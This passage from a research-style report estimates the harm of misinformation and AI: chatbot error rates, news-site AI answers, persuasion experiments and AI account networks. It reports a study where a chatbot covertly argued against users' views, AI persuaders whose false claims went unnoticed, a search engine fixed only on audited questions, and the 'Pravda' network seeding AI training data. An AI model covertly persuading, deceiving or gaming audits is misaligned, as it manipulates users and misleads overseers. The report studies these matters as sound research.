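| OpenAI | ChatGPT traffic | Answers with a major false claim | 4.8% to 22% |
| *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* | Real conversations | Conversations with any hallucination | 41% |

OpenAI's figures fit the formula best because they cover whole answers to real questions and separate serious errors from trivial ones, but they are the hardest for outsiders to verify. Chat histories donated by a representative panel would be a better source, because researchers could measure all three factors on the same people.

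### What AI answers changed on a news site

Error rates don't measure whether AI answers change what people read. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* by Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) reports a randomised experiment that The Washington Post ran on its website from 1 October to 7 November 2024, a period that included the US presidential election. The newspaper assigned 37,561 readers to two groups when they first used the site's search box. The control group saw the usual list of articles, and the other group saw the same list below an AI answer that summarised and linked to up to five of the newspaper's articles.

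Readers who got AI answers searched 29% more often. They opened 18% fewer articles per search, but because they searched more, they opened 6% more articles in total. When the researchers also counted the AI answers as information, consumption rose by 82%. Readers' attention spread over more topics, with the ten most popular making up 36.7% of what the average reader consumed, compared with 40.7% in the control group. But readers also had more in common, since consumption of the most widely read topics rose by 69%.

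The 82% increase depends heavily on how the researchers counted. They gave each displayed answer the same weight as an opened article, whether or not the person read the answer. The average rose from 1.36 items per reader to 2.48, with only about 0.08 of the increase coming from opening more articles and the rest from answers appearing on the screen. Consumption also rose when the researchers counted words or time spent on pages, though time on the site rose by only 13%.

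The experiment shows how much a log of page visits can miss. Based on opened articles alone, the most widely read topics reached 36.9% of the control group and 35.1% of the readers with AI answers. With the answers included, they reached 55.4% of the second group. Someone who had only the log would have concluded that AI answers slightly reduced the reach of major news. The experiment did not measure accuracy, and its answers drew only on one newspaper's archive, so the results don't cover summaries that draw on the whole web.

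### When chatbots replace worse sources

A false answer from a chatbot adds to the total only if the person would otherwise have found a true one. The net effect is therefore:

change in false answers = factual questions moved to AI × (AI error rate − error rate of the source it replaced)

If people ask a chatbot 1,000 questions they used to ask elsewhere, and it is wrong 5% of the time, they get 50 false answers. That is 30 fewer than they would have gotten from a source that was wrong 8% of the time, and 30 more than from one that was wrong 2% of the time.

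NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) offers the most direct comparison with search. In July 2026, the American public radio network and NewsGuard tested six chatbots and four search engines on 15 falsehoods spread by Russia, China and Iran or their allies. They asked a neutral question about each falsehood and a leading question that assumed it was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time and left them unchallenged less often than search results did.

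This is a fairly strong result for chatbots, because the test was lenient towards search engines. A page of search results failed only if all its relevant links repeated the falsehood, so a page with one good link and nine bad ones passed, even though a reader might click on a bad one. AI search summaries did worse overall than both chatbots and ordinary search results. Google's summaries debunked most of the falsehoods, but Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of them.

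NPR's test has the same limit as NewsGuard's, since few people ask about these stories. Google called the questions "rare". Companies can also change how their products respond to the specific questions that auditors show them. Microsoft's search engine stopped producing summaries for the failed questions after NPR shared them with the company. This would improve its score on a repeat of the test without necessarily improving its other answers.

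Xu and colleagues' data also suggest that AI summaries can draw on more credible sources than people would otherwise see. On a scale of website credibility from 0 to 1, the sites that Google's summaries cited averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for sites on the first page of ordinary results. The scale covered only 60% of the links in the summaries and 49% of those in the ordinary results, and left out many social media pages.

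To test the effect of chatbots on beliefs, Luettgau and colleagues asked 1,147 people in the UK to rate true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19. Each person then researched two of the four topics, using either a chatbot or a search engine, and rated the statements again. Research strengthened belief in the true statements and weakened belief in the false ones by a similar amount in both groups. The chatbot users took about 18 minutes on average and the search users about 20. In a further experiment with 1,711 people, instructing GPT-4o to persuade or to flatter users made no measurable difference.

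The paper concludes that chatbots inform people "to the same extent" as search, which is slightly more than the data can support. The researchers had decided in advance to treat a difference of up to 0.05 in either direction as negligible. Their estimate was 0.02, but the interval ran from −0.09 to 0.13. They cite as further support that this interval contains the whole negligible range, but the usual test for equivalence requires the interval to fit inside that range. The effect of research itself was 0.26, so chatbots could plausibly have been anywhere from a third less effective than search to 50% more effective. Either way, the results are hard to reconcile with the fear that looking up politics on a chatbot leaves people misinformed.

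The participants were also using 2024 models to research topics the experimenters had chosen. People at home may ask one question and stop, or ask in a way that invites the answer they want. One user in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* asked about the safety of Covid vaccines and dismissed the correct replies as propaganda. In Pew Research Center's 2026 survey, 28% of US adults said chatbots made them better informed and 5% said chatbots made them less informed, but people can't report errors they never noticed.

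Researchers still lack good measurements of which sources people replace with chatbots. In *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) used browsing records from the home computers of more than 200,000 US households between 2021 and 2024. After households started using ChatGPT, the time they spent on other sites fell most in categories such as search and news. Researchers could use similar records to check whether untrustworthy sites lost more or fewer visits than reliable ones. This would also help interpret the fall in visits to untrustworthy sites between the 2020 and 2024 elections, since some of those readers may have moved to chatbots.

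## Estimating harm from exposure

Visits, views and false answers are all counts of exposure. To estimate harm, researchers also need to know how much each exposure changes what people believe or do. They multiply the number of exposures to each kind of content by the average effect of one exposure, then add up the results:

harm = sum, over all kinds of content, of (number of exposures × effect of one exposure)

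Suppose the average person sees two mildly misleading posts about a medicine and 0.1 outright lies. If each misleading post lowers the chance of taking the medicine by 1 percentage point and each lie lowers it by 5, the average person's chance falls by 2 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.5 points. The milder posts account for four-fifths of that drop.

### Vaccine stories on Facebook

Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand made the best-known calculation of this type in a 2024 *Science* paper about Covid-19 vaccine stories on Facebook. They showed thousands of survey participants headlines from 130 stories, some from mainstream outlets and some known to be false, and measured how the headlines changed participants' intention to get vaccinated. According to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), a headline's effect could be reliably predicted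 from how strongly it suggested that the vaccine was bad for people's health. The researchers then used crowd ratings and language software to predict the effect of each of the 13,206 vaccine links viewed widely on Facebook between January and March 2021, and took the number of users who had viewed each one from Facebook's data.

Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation drew 8.7 million of the 2.7 billion views, or 0.3%, according to *Study*, a summary from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious-disease research centre. Seeing a false claim lowered the intention to get vaccinated by about 1.5 percentage points. Facebook had roughly 233 million US users, so the flagged links drew about 0.037 views per user. Multiplying 0.037 by 1.5 gives an average drop of 0.056 points per user, close to the published estimate of 0.05.

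Unflagged headlines that cast doubt on the vaccine did less damage per view than flagged ones, yet they lowered vaccination intentions by 2.28 points per user, 46 times as much. They must therefore have had more than 46 times as many views, or over 400 million. The most viewed link was a Chicago Tribune story about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after vaccination, with 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links combined. The article said the cause of death was uncertain, but most people who saw the headline in their feed probably never opened it.

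Misinformation caused very little of the harm if only flagged falsehoods count, but most of it if the definition includes misleading content, such as a headline that implies without evidence that a vaccine killed someone. Sites with low credibility ratings received 5.1% of the views, or about 138 million. Even if every one of those views had gone to a headline that cast doubt on the vaccine, a list of those sites would have missed about two-thirds of the 400 million views.

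The totals are less certain than the ratio between them. Survey participants read the headlines because the researchers asked them to, while Facebook users may scroll past. The researchers measured intentions, not vaccinations, and they tested only about one headline for every 100 whose effect they predicted. These errors probably affect both kinds of headline in similar ways, so they partly cancel out in the factor of 46. Repeated exposure could change the ratio, however, because the calculation treats a user's fifth alarming headline as having the same effect as the first. If later headlines have less effect, the estimate for unflagged stories falls more, because the average user saw about two of those and almost no flagged ones.

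In an exploratory analysis, the researchers estimated that as many as 3 million more Americans could have got vaccinated if Facebook users had not seen the sceptical content. A drop of 2.28 percentage points in vaccination intentions across 233 million users is about 5.3 million people, so the researchers seem to have assumed that slightly more than half of those people missed a vaccination as a result.

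### What one conversation with an AI does

Almost none of those vaccine stories can have been written by AI, since they date from early 2021. The best measurements of AI's effect per exposure come from conversations with chatbots. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a set of experiments comparing AI systems with increasingly skilled people. Participants in the UK rated their agreement with a policy stance from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a partner who argued for it, and rated it again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

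The AI systems moved people 13.9 points further than a chat about a neutral subject did, compared with 4.7 points for ordinary online workers, 6.9 for professional canvassers, and 8.3 for elite competitive debaters. The debaters, four of whom were world champions, had chosen the topics themselves, and the researchers had paid them for about eight hours of preparation.

The AI's advantage came from how much it wrote, which was 294 words per reply compared with the debaters' 54. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and typing speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell when a partner made false claims. The correlation between the share of a partner's claims that were false and participants'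 feeling that the partner had lied was 0.05.

Most of the effect had faded when the researchers asked the same people again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could no longer distinguish from zero.

These results fit earlier ones. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that in experiments in four countries, chatbots moved opposition voters' preferences by 10 points or more in many cases. But all these studies measure the effect on people who are already in a persuasive conversation. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. A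 paid survey guarantees that participants receive the message.

### Why the effects shrink in ordinary use

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested open and hidden persuasion on the same population. They built a chatbot with web search and a phone app, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for a month. They then assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used the ordinary chatbot. At the end, people in one of these groups each had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

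The researchers measured the share of people who would vote for a payment of $1,500 a month. Eight weeks of hidden arguments moved that share 1 percentage point in the intended direction, with an interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect could be zero. One open conversation moved it 21 points. On an average of three questions, the effect was 0.034 standard deviations for the hidden arguments, just large enough to distinguish from zero, and 0.36 for the open conversation.

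The 21 points and Hackenburg and colleagues' 13.9 are in different units. Velez and colleagues counted people who switched between supporting and not supporting the payment, while Hackenburg and colleagues averaged positions on a scale. Velez and colleagues also used a five-point scale, on which the open conversation moved people 0.49 of a possible 4 points, or about 12%. The two teams studied different issues in different countries but found nearly the same effect for one open conversation. The hidden arguments moved people about 1% of the scale.

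Few people received much of the hidden argument. By the fifth week, only a third of the group had encountered it, so the researchers added economic news and suggested conversation topics to the app for everyone, which almost doubled that share. Overall, the chatbot raised basic income in 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the argument.

However, the lack of exposure explains only part of the gap. The hidden instructions raised the share of people who heard at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If each of those people had moved as far as someone in an open conversation, the average effect would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or 0.18 standard deviations. The actual effect was 0.034, about a fifth of that, so each exposure was also less persuasive than an open conversation. Passages that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words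 per hidden conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. People whose earlier conversations had offered more openings heard 2.4 times as many of these arguments as those with the fewest, and were no more persuaded.

Timing probably also matters. The researchers asked about the open conversation minutes after it ended, but a hidden argument might have come weeks before the final survey. Among people who had an opening for the argument in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect of hearing it was 0.14, twice the figure for everyone who heard it. These people used the chatbot differently from the rest, so the comparison is only suggestive.

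People who received the hidden arguments were also more likely to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them and less willing to keep using it. A company that tried harder to persuade users might change more minds per conversation but lose more users.

There may be even fewer opportunities in ordinary use, because Velez and colleagues paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week. They cite a count by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude chatbot, in which 0.51% of US conversations in late September 2026 were about elections or voting. At that rate, someone who has ten conversations a week would discuss elections or voting about once every 20 weeks.

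A determined company could do more than the experiment did. Velez and colleagues only changed the chatbot's instructions, which they kept restrained, and did not use a model trained to persuade or feed it slanted sources. Their result also covers only people who open a chatbot for their own purposes. Campaigns can also start the conversation, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to exchange text messages with voters. The effect of these exchanges depends on how many people reply and how long they keep replying.

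### A low and a high estimate

None of these experiments measured the effect of a misleading AI video in a feed, so an estimate has to use an effect measured for something else. A high value is the 1.5 points that Allen and colleagues found for a false vaccine claim, assuming the effect doesn't fade. A low value is about 0.2 points, which would remain if that effect faded as much as the effect of Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations did.

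Browsing panels give a low estimate of exposure, and platform samples give a high one. American adults averaged about six visits to untrustworthy sites in the 39 days around the 2020 election. AI-generated sites accounted for a small fraction of such visits in 2024. No percentage has been published, but a guess of 5% would make about 0.3 of the six visits. On TikTok, someone who watched 90 videos a day for 39 days would see 3,510. If 20% were on the topics that SIMODS covered and a quarter of those were misinformation, as in its October 2025 sample, about 176 would be misleading, 24% of them with AI images or video.

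| Input | Low | High | Total if only this input is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposures to misinformation per person, in 39 days | 6 | 176 | 1.8 points |
| Share of those exposures that are AI-generated | 5% | 24% | 0.3 points |
| Lasting effect of one exposure | 0.2 points | 1.5 points | 0.45 points |
| All three | 0.06 points | 63 points | |

The high estimate is about 1,000 times the low one. If a one-point shift means that one person in 100 changes their mind, the low estimate is 600 changed minds per million adults, and the high estimate is 630,000 per million TikTok viewers, or about one new false belief per viewer every two months.

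The number of exposures changes the result most, by a factor of 29, compared with 7.5 for the effect of one exposure and about five for AI's share. Of that factor of 29, a factor of four comes from the assumed share of viewing on these topics, because a share of 5% instead of 20% would reduce the 176 videos to 44. The remaining factor of about seven comes mostly from counting what appears in a feed instead of visits to websites.

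This ranking holds only for these ranges. The true lasting effect could be far below 0.2 points, and if it is close to zero, even a large number of views would cause little harm. Eady and colleagues found no measurable relationship between exposure to the 2016 Russian posts on Twitter and changes in attitudes, although those posts are very different from health advice on TikTok.

Even with these inputs, the high estimate is probably too high. It assumes that every video is as alarming as a false claim about a vaccine, that the twentieth video about lemon juice has as much effect as the first, and that heavy viewers don't already believe what they see. The calculation covers a typical TikTok viewer, not a typical adult, and combines prevalence measured in four European countries with a viewing figure from elsewhere.

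This estimate also attributes the whole effect of every AI-generated post to AI. If three-quarters of those posts would have appeared anyway in another form with the same effect, the harm due to AI would fall from 63 points to 16. SIMODS did not try to measure that fraction. The fraction could be much lower for an invented doctor with a daily video than for a picture of a lemon.

A full estimate of harm would also include false answers from chatbots. At the rates calculated earlier, someone who asks 20 questions a week would get between one and 12 answers with a major false claim in 39 days. The lower end of that range is about three times the 0.3 exposures to AI-generated sites in the low estimate. A false answer may do more harm than one video because the person asked for it, but it may also concern something trivial.

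### Harms that an average can miss

Some researchers dispute the premise of calculations like these. In 2024 *Nature* published Budak and colleagues' review alongside a commentary by Ullrich Ecker and colleagues, who argued that misinformation is a bigger threat to democracy than people think. In *Why misinformation must not be ignored*, Ecker, Tay and colleagues (2025) reject both the claim that misinformation is too rare to be a serious concern and the claim that it has no causal effect on politics or behaviour. In the abstract, they call misinformation a "nontrivial" part of the information environment that can change people's beliefs, decisions and behaviour for the worse.

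The vaccine study supports them on causation, since its randomised experiments found that false headlines lowered people's intentions to get vaccinated. It also shows that a harmful effect per view doesn't establish a large total harm. Flagged falsehoods had the stronger effect per view but did little in total, because few people saw them. Much of the disagreement about how rare misinformation is comes from definitions. Budak and colleagues mostly rely on studies of untrustworthy websites, and a count that included the Chicago Tribune headline would be much larger. *"Fake news"-style misinformation is only a fraction of what deceives voters*, a magazine article about the *Nature* exchange, makes a similar point and calls for political elites and mainstream media to answer for what they publish.

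Total or average exposure is enough to estimate harm if harm rises in proportion to exposure, but it may not rise that way. Suppose 1,000 people see a total of 1,000 videos promoting a fake cancer cure. If each video raises the viewer's chance of refusing treatment by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of refusals is one, whether everyone sees one video or ten people see 100 each. If instead nobody refuses treatment until they have seen 50 videos, and one in five does after that, the even spread produces no refusals and the concentrated one produces two, even though the average is one video per person in both cases.

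Exposure is very concentrated, which can increase harm but can also reduce it if the heaviest viewers were already convinced or if repeated exposure has less and less effect. The evidence is thin. In Dahlke and Hancock's study of the 2020 election, each additional visit to an untrustworthy site was associated with only a tiny increase in false belief among conservatives. Velez and colleagues found no added effect from extra hidden arguments, but few people in their study heard more than a handful. Neither study had many people at the extreme of exposure, where the worst outcomes would be. Budak and colleagues agree that the risk is greatest for the most exposed users, so both sides want data on them.

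#### Networks of AI accounts

Another objection is that content can do harm without being false. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes networks of AI-controlled accounts that keep stable identities, remember past exchanges, coordinate towards a goal and adjust to people's reactions with little supervision. Such accounts could create a "synthetic consensus", the impression that many unconnected people agree. People often judge what is normal or true by how many others seem to think it, which is reasonable only if those others made up their own minds.

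Suppose 16 people have commented on a local housing plan, seven in favour and nine against. One operator then uses four accounts to add comments in favour, so the visible majority now supports the plan, eleven to nine. None of the four comments needs to contain a false statement. SIMODS fact-checkers would class them as opinion, so they would not raise the measured prevalence of misinformation.

Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that the Russian operation of 2016 is a weak precedent. They attribute its lack of detectable effect partly to the cost and slow pace of running operations by hand, which AI could remove. But the networks would still need an audience, and cheaper posting does not remove the limit on people's attention, just as it did not for AI-written websites that few people read. Schroeder and colleagues also say only that the harms may occur, especially where platforms reward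 coordinated posting. Their article appeared in *Science* in January 2026 (UBC Science, *AI swarms could hijack democracy—without anyone noticing*, 2026). One co-author, David Rand, also worked on the vaccine study, so this is not simply a dispute between people who count exposures and people who don't.

Experiments so far have tested only parts of the mechanism. In a simulation, AI accounts amplified each other's posts and converged on the same talking points. Telling the accounts who their teammates were produced almost as much coordination as letting them plan together, according to USC Viterbi's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026). This shows that AI accounts need little instruction to coordinate, but the simulation included no voters, so it did not measure persuasion.

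In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), people and AI agents exchanged messages in pairs over 40 rounds until their groups settled on a shared description. People were less willing to adopt wording from a partner they took for an AI, but this reluctance weakened when AI agents made up a large share of the group. Agreeing on a description is very different from choosing a government, but the result suggests measuring how much of each discussion comes from AI accounts, which exposure studies don't do. A network that supplied 2% of the comments people see nationwide might supply half of those in one town's group.

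Schroeder and colleagues also describe networks that seem to publish for machines, such as the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which duplicates articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that AI companies will collect them as training data. A browsing panel would record almost no exposure to these sites even if their claims reached many people through chatbots. Audits of chatbot answers can detect such claims. In the audit by NPR and NewsGuard, the chatbots debunked most of the foreign falsehoods.

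#### Losing trust without seeing a fake

People may also come to distrust accurate news just because they know convincing fakes exist. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, tested this with 17,199 readers of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a large German newspaper, in February and March 2025. Half of them had to identify the AI-generated pictures in three pairs. The rest saw similar pictures, all real, and had to name the countries where they were taken. On average, the first group got 28% of its questions right and the second got 88%.

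The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by about 0.3 standard deviations and lowered trust in news by 0.1. In updated results that Campante and colleagues (2026) presented under the same title, trust fell by 0.05. The two figures probably measure different things, because a combined index of trust in six outlets and platforms fell by 0.09 standard deviations (0.037 on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.397), while trust in each outlet alone fell by about 0.04 to 0.07.

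Readers who took the AI quiz trusted the newspaper slightly less, but they visited its pages 2.5% more often over the next three days. The increase shrank over the following weeks and was not distinguishable from zero after the fifth day. After five months, though, these readers were about a third less likely to have cancelled their subscriptions. Campante and colleagues explain this with a model in which AI makes every source less reliable, but careful sources lose less reliability than the rest, so a trusted newspaper becomes more valuable even as people trust it a little less.

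It is less clear how this would work for people without a trusted newspaper. About 94% of the participants were subscribers, who gave the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* an average trust score of 2.9 out of 3. Light readers did not visit more often after the quiz. Someone who gets news mainly from TikTok might respond to the same doubt by giving up on news, and this experiment could not detect that. In a different sample of 1,683 people surveyed in February 2026, the quiz had no detectable effect on concern or trust. They might have already known how hard AI pictures are to spot and may have lost most of that trust before the quiz, or the smaller sample may have missed an effect.

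The formula can include this kind of harm if warnings count as content. Most people hear about AI fakes far more often than they see one that fools them. In Yan and colleagues' survey, people who encountered more news about AI were more worried about its use in the election. Even a very small loss of trust per warning could add up across a population, and neither SIMODS nor the browsing panels would record it.

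#### Real evidence dismissed as fake

The same doubt could increase the "liar's dividend", in which a politician dismisses a genuine recording as AI-made. Simon, Altay and Mercier thought in 2023 that the evidence for this was limited.

The nearest evidence comes from a news experiment, not a political scandal. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues showed 2,870 UK adults the same article with either a news agency photograph or a matching AI image. Many people thought the real photograph was AI-generated. Those who thought an image was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the outlet's newsletter and rated the outlet lower by a similar amount, even when the photograph was authentic. Whether people actually saw the photograph or the AI image made little difference to average demand.

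This experiment shows that people do reject real pictures and that those who do tend to have a lower opinion of the source, but not that the mistake caused the lower opinion. The researchers chose which image each person saw, but not what the person believed about it, and readers who already disliked an outlet may be quicker to suspect its photographs. Also, nobody in the experiment had a motive to lie.

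To measure the liar's dividend directly, researchers could play people a genuine recording, tell a randomly chosen group that the speaker claims AI made it, and compare how many people in each group believe the recording. Exposure would be the number of people who hear such a denial, which could be very large because one denial by a national leader can reach more people than any single fake. Tools that people use to check images may also help liars, since Grok wrongly flagged 21% of real images in Chrysidis and colleagues' test.
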